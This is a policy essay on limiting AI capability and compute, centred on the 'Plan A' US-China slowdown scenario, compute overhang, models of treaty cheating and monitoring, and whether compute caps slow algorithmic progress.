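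Perplexity would appeal to an enforcer because it is a single number that changes smoothly, and a tester can calculate it from any text without writing exam questions that models will soon find too easy. If most skills improve together, it can also stand in for many of them. But no perplexity score naturally marks the point where AI matches people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even small models of the time predicted text better than people did. The companies would therefore have to decide what models at each level of perplexity could do and set limits to match.

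Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, for instance, can make a model much better at finishing a long task without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, and their models could become far more capable while staying within the limit.

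Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Perplexity depends on which text the tester uses and on how the model gives its probabilities. A company could train a model to predict slightly worse on the kind of text in the test while keeping its other skills. Testers could make this harder by keeping the text secret and changing it often, but they would still learn little from the number about which skills a model had. Documents about biological weapons make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so filtering them out would barely change a model's perplexity and would not help a company stay within the limit.

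## What economic growth does to a cap over time

A cap on AI capability that holds in its first year may fail in its fifth if the economy keeps growing. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, is the most detailed attempt to combine growth with a cap. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal between the United States and China. Even with the deal, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of roughly 70% a year.

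### How Plan A combines growth with a cap

The two governments first take joint control of the AI chip supply and move existing chips into data centres that both can inspect. Companies may still train models there and sell them, but no model may exceed a shared ceiling on capability. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries raise this ceiling at the same rate from the early 2030s until the pause in the mid-2030s. They then use their existing AIs to work out how to build stronger ones safely.

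The ceiling limits how capable each AI is, not how many copies companies can run, so companies can keep adding AI workers and robots during the pause. These additions produce most of the growth in American output, which rises by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039.

Plan A also steers companies towards improving their models with more compute instead of better algorithms, which are harder to guard than chips. Plentiful compute lets companies choose safer methods that would otherwise take too much of it, such as using large models that reason in text people can read.

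The plan limits the economy directly. AI-run industry may operate only in special economic zones, which are monitored like the data centres. Countries may at most quadruple their production of robots and compute each year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, about one for every four Americans, and compute equal to 5 billion H100 chips. That much compute is 250 times what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Companies trade permits under the cap, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

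That price is a rough measure of the growth the cap prevents. A company would pay $200,000 only if it expected one more robot to earn at least that much beyond the cost of building and running it. But a fourfold limit is loose today, since the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. It would start to restrict growth once robots were building chip factories and more robots.

The limit of one doubling a year that Rodriguez and Cox describe seems to fit a later stage of the plan. In a supplement to the plan, which the research organisation Forethought quotes in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by 26% to 100% a year, and growth of 100% is one doubling.

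Many readers find Plan A's economic projections too optimistic. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) lists this among the ten most common criticisms and partly agrees, but argues that the plan would still work if growth were much slower. Slower growth would make the robot permits cheap or unnecessary, so how much the plan limits wealth depends on whether the forecast boom happens.

### Why the plan still limits growth

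The main reason is rivalry between countries. If one economy grows at a rate g and another at a rate h, then after n years:

**change in relative size = ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h))^n**

In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they start at the same size, the American economy is about nine times as large as China's after ten years ((2.5 ÷ 2)^10 ≈ 9.3).

| Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Leader's relative gain after 10 years | Time for the leader's relative size to double |
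|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | × 1.1 | 71 years |
| 85% | 60% | × 4.3 | 5 years |
| 150% | 100% | × 9.3 | 3 years |

In the top and bottom rows, the leader grows at one and a half times the follower's rate. A government has decades to respond to such a gap at ordinary growth rates, but it might have one presidential term in an automated economy.

A cap on AI capability wouldn't stop one country from growing richer than its rival, because that could happen even if both ran identical models. The richer country could then outbuild the poorer one in almost any kind of weapon. Plan A therefore treats general wealth as a strategic threat in itself once it grows fast enough. This reason for limiting wealth would not apply to a singleton, because it would have no rival.

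Robots also matter because they can build chip factories. If the deal collapsed, a country with billions of robots could quickly replace any chips it had given up, so a limit on chips has to cover the machines that could make more. The limit widens as Olson's argument implies, although here the planners intend it from the start.

The choice of limit would be hard to negotiate. Equal caps per person would allow China about four times as many robots as the United States. Equal growth rates would preserve the ratio at signing, which would give each government a reason to build quickly beforehand.

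### A faster acceleration if the deal fails

Compute that accumulates under the cap creates a compute overhang. Tom Davidson of Forethought compares this to stacking dry tinder inside a city with a fire at the gates. The fire represents a self-sustaining acceleration of AI research by AI.

By his reading of the supplement, compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and the start of 2033, then about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an acceleration about five times faster:

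**speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)**

Each tenfold build-up makes the acceleration five times faster, so a hundredfold build-up makes it 25 times faster. A ten-thousandfold build-up makes it 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. He uses the middle of the supplement's range for the later years. The ends of the range would give about 240 and 1,600 for the ten-thousandfold build-up.

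These numbers assume that compute is the only limit on research speed. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed time. For example, more chips can't shorten an experiment that needs a week to show a result. The table shows, under three assumptions, how long an acceleration would take in later years if it would have taken a year in 2030. The square-root column uses the relation between compute and research speed in Gan's models.

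| Compute relative to 2030 | Five times faster per tenfold increase | Speed rises with the square root of compute | Five times faster, but 5% of the year cannot shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 15 days | 37 days | 32 days |
| 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days | 19 days |

A small amount of unavoidable waiting removes most of the difference between 2033 and 2040. But even 37 days is very little time for governments to notice a violation, agree that it happened and respond.

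The overhang could also destabilise the pause before anyone breaks it. A government that thinks a rival could reach superintelligence within weeks has a reason to move first. As the decade goes on, more companies and countries acquire enough compute to attempt superintelligence. They would also have better algorithms available, because Plan A makes companies publish their research even when regulators forbid them to use it.

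How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that if an uncontrolled acceleration was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster hardly matters. If a shortage of compute would have prevented the acceleration and the risk was only 10%, building up compute could make things far worse.

A later acceleration would also start with more knowledge of how to make AI safe. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan fitted that number to an example from the AI Futures Project, so it is not independent evidence. But it shows that someone who expects safety research to go well can accept a much larger overhang than someone who doesn't.

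### Whether governments would destroy the surplus

Kokotajlo's team planned for the overhang. In Plan A, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one side breaks the deal, the other stops sending messages and destroys the data centres. Both then fall back on smaller reserves of chips, in roughly the proportions they held before the deal.

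Forethought questions whether a government could detect a violation and act on it within days. Davidson worries most that it would choose not to act. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. If the United States cheated and China carried out the threat, both would have to rely on their reserves, and the United States would have ten times as much compute in reserve as China. China would therefore lose its own data centres and fall further behind in compute if it retaliated.

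To keep the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would have to destroy chip factories and robots too. After enough growth, these would make up most of the physical economy. The threat therefore becomes less believable every year, because carrying it out would mean destroying more. The Allies gave up their ceilings on German industry after World War II partly to save a few hundred million dollars a year in aid.

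Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems decide whether to retaliate, without waiting for human approval. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of two economies.

### Freezing chips, or stopping altogether

Davidson would rather begin by banning new AI chips and chip factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software, so that no overhang of chips builds up. This approach would also be easier to reverse than Plan A. Governments could build data centres later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, whereas reversing Plan A would mean demolishing data centres that people had come to depend on.

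Relying on software is also risky, because algorithms leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and developers short of compute might turn to smaller models whose reasoning people can't read. Davidson thinks developers could reduce the leakage by favouring algorithms that work well only with a lot of compute, but he isn't sure which plan is safer overall.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a similar version, "Plan A*", and thought that restricting the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The gain depends on how quickly software improves without larger training runs. One estimate is that methods improve by only about 9% a year at a constant scale. If that is right, the freeze would be close to a complete pause.

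Freezing chips would reduce growth more than Plan A does. AI workers run on chips, so their number could rise only as better software let each chip run more of them. Farms, factories and shops could keep growing at ordinary rates, but the boom from automation would be much smaller. If AI did most of the work in an economy, a hard limit on chips would come close to capping wealth.

The scenario also describes a stricter option, Plan S, in which all the major countries ban AI research and progress slows at least tenfold. The AI Futures Project calls it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team doesn't recommend it because the agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefers Plan S. He doubts that people working with AI would reach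 the right answers about safety, but thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades governments to stop.

Growth gives people a reason to keep Plan A. The scenario's American government pays every citizen a dividend, which Plan S does not offer. Astral Codex Ten puts the dividend at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The second figure is more than the scenario's economy could plausibly produce per person in today's dollars, and Alexander notes that he has adjusted it for extreme falls in prices. Whatever the dividend's real value, voters would lose a lot if the deal collapsed.

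Neither plan can be relied on to last for decades. Alexander notes that the main nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. One of Plan A's supplements estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, an agreement would have an 18% chance of lasting 25 years. A slower plan has to last longer, so it would be safer only if it were considerably more stable.

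### The time left to answer a breakout

Gan models how growing compute affects a pause between two rivals. The follower is six months behind the leader, and at first about 81% of its progress comes from learning what the leader has discovered. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer. It therefore needs 12 months to cover a six-month gap. A simplified version of the calculation is:

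**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d**

Here d is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the follower's speed from copying divided by its speed from its own research. For a 12-month catch-up and a six-month lead, d is about 0.13 and u is about 3.9.

Both countries keep buying chips during the pause. With the same compute growth and square-root rule as in Gan's model of a single company, a secret programme could do its own research four times as fast after two years. That lowers u to about 1 and the catch-up time to about five months. The full model, in which research also speeds up during the chase, gives 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 after two. The capability gap between the countries hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to respond if the follower cheats.

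A shorter response time requires more monitoring. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2, while one that is caught in time ends up in the race. With these values, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

**monitoring ≥ 0.383 ÷ months available to respond**

Monitoring is measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would find evidence of cheating. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and a unit of monitoring costs each of them 27, so neither will pay for more than about 0.056 units (1.5 ÷ 27). At that level of monitoring, the response time must be at least 6.89 months for the agreement to hold. The response time falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause, and at least one country would then do better by cheating or refusing to pay.

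| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

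Gan chose the values of the four outcomes and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and assumed that the follower always has 12 months to answer cheating by the leader. The six-month lag and the initial 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the growth of compute is another assumption. The date of 18.9 months is therefore an illustration. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it depends only on a secret programme getting faster when it has more chips.

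"Supportable" is also a weak standard. In the model, a 32% chance of catching cheating in time is enough to deter it at the start of the pause, because a rival that is caught loses so much. A government that wanted to be fairly sure of catching its rival would need a much higher chance. The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after restarting.

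The danger of a race can prevent a deal. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching someone cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. Six months of safety research make it credible, and the agreement can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Plan A differs from Gan's example in two ways that have opposite effects. Compute grows more slowly during Plan A's five-year pause, doubling every one to three years. If it doubled every 18 months, the simplified formula suggests that the response time would reach the 6.89-month limit after roughly four to five years, close to the end of the pause. But Plan A also makes the two countries more alike by publishing algorithms and giving China more than half as much compute as the United States. China's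 own research could then run at about three-quarters of the American speed, according to the square-root rule. Gan finds that even a follower that is six months behind, works at 71% of the leader's speed and has nothing left to copy would catch up in six months, which is too soon for an agreement on these terms.

Growth could also help the agreement. If all the values in Gan's example doubled while monitoring cost the same, the effect would be the same as halving the cost of monitoring, and the last date would move from month 18.9 to month 31.8. In Plan A, the economy doubles in just over a year. But monitoring would probably get more expensive as well, since inspectors would have more data centres and robots to watch, and a dangerous amount of hidden compute would be a shrinking share of the total.

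### Better methods and ordinary devices

Growth and research can also undermine a cap without anyone breaking it, by making dangerous models cheaper to train. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) asked whether limits on compute would prevent this. He listed 36 pre-training advances used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one from the paper that introduced it.

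Researchers with only eight H100s, which cost around $240,000, could have made about half the advances. About half would also have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no computation, though some of these needed many chips for a short time. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 could repeat them in about 12 hours.

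Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His estimates of the compute needed for past advances leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true requirements may have been higher, but researchers under a cap would also try harder to economise. Among advances that needed substantial compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the typical advance in 2028 would use around 1,000 H100s, and a limit near that level might slow research.

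A count of advances gives small and large ones equal weight, and many bring their full benefit only in a large training run. Barnett's result is therefore compatible with the estimate that 88% of recent efficiency gains depended on scale. Researchers could invent something like the transformer under a strict cap, but they would need many more chips to get most of the benefit. So a limit on compute is better at stopping people from using a discovery than from making it.

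Plan A relies on this difference when it requires companies to publish their algorithms. A company that can't keep a discovery secret has less reason to race for one. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, a critic replied that researchers gave away most of the important ideas in AI, including the transformer, without the reward that secrecy offers. The critic would restrict publication instead. A member of the project answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

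A richer person can buy a larger training run. Suppose training a dangerous model costs $1 billion today, chip prices fall by 30% a year, and anyone can buy chips. The table shows how long it would take someone who can spend $100,000 today to afford that training run if their budget grew with the economy.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Wealth frozen | Wealth grows 2% a year | Wealth grows 85% a year |
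|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 6.3 years | 6.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 9% | 21 years | 20 years | 9 years |

In an ordinary economy, freezing wealth would gain at most a year. In an automated one, it would gain two years if methods improved quickly and about 12 if they improved slowly. The gain might be larger if the freeze also slowed research on chips and methods.

Plan A avoids much of this problem by controlling who can buy AI chips, but its exemption for phones and laptops might have to end if their production approached twice its current level. At present growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten. An industry growing by 85% a year would reach that level in about 13 months. Governments could then require tradable permits for ordinary chips and leave sales of redesigned ones unlimited. Buyers would pay more for some devices, at least for a while, but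 nobody would need a licence to own one.

Better training methods could make phones and laptops a problem even if their number stayed the same. If methods became ten times as efficient, training a model as capable as today's best would take 0.5–1% of these devices worldwide instead of 5–10%, although linking so many would still be very difficult.

Once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, rivals could no longer be confident the other side was keeping the deal. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that cheap measures could delay this point, but that preventing it entirely might take authoritarian-seeming measures or "a generalized slowdown of economic progress". Plan A calls for solving the safety problem within a decade or two, before ordinary hardware can train such an AI.
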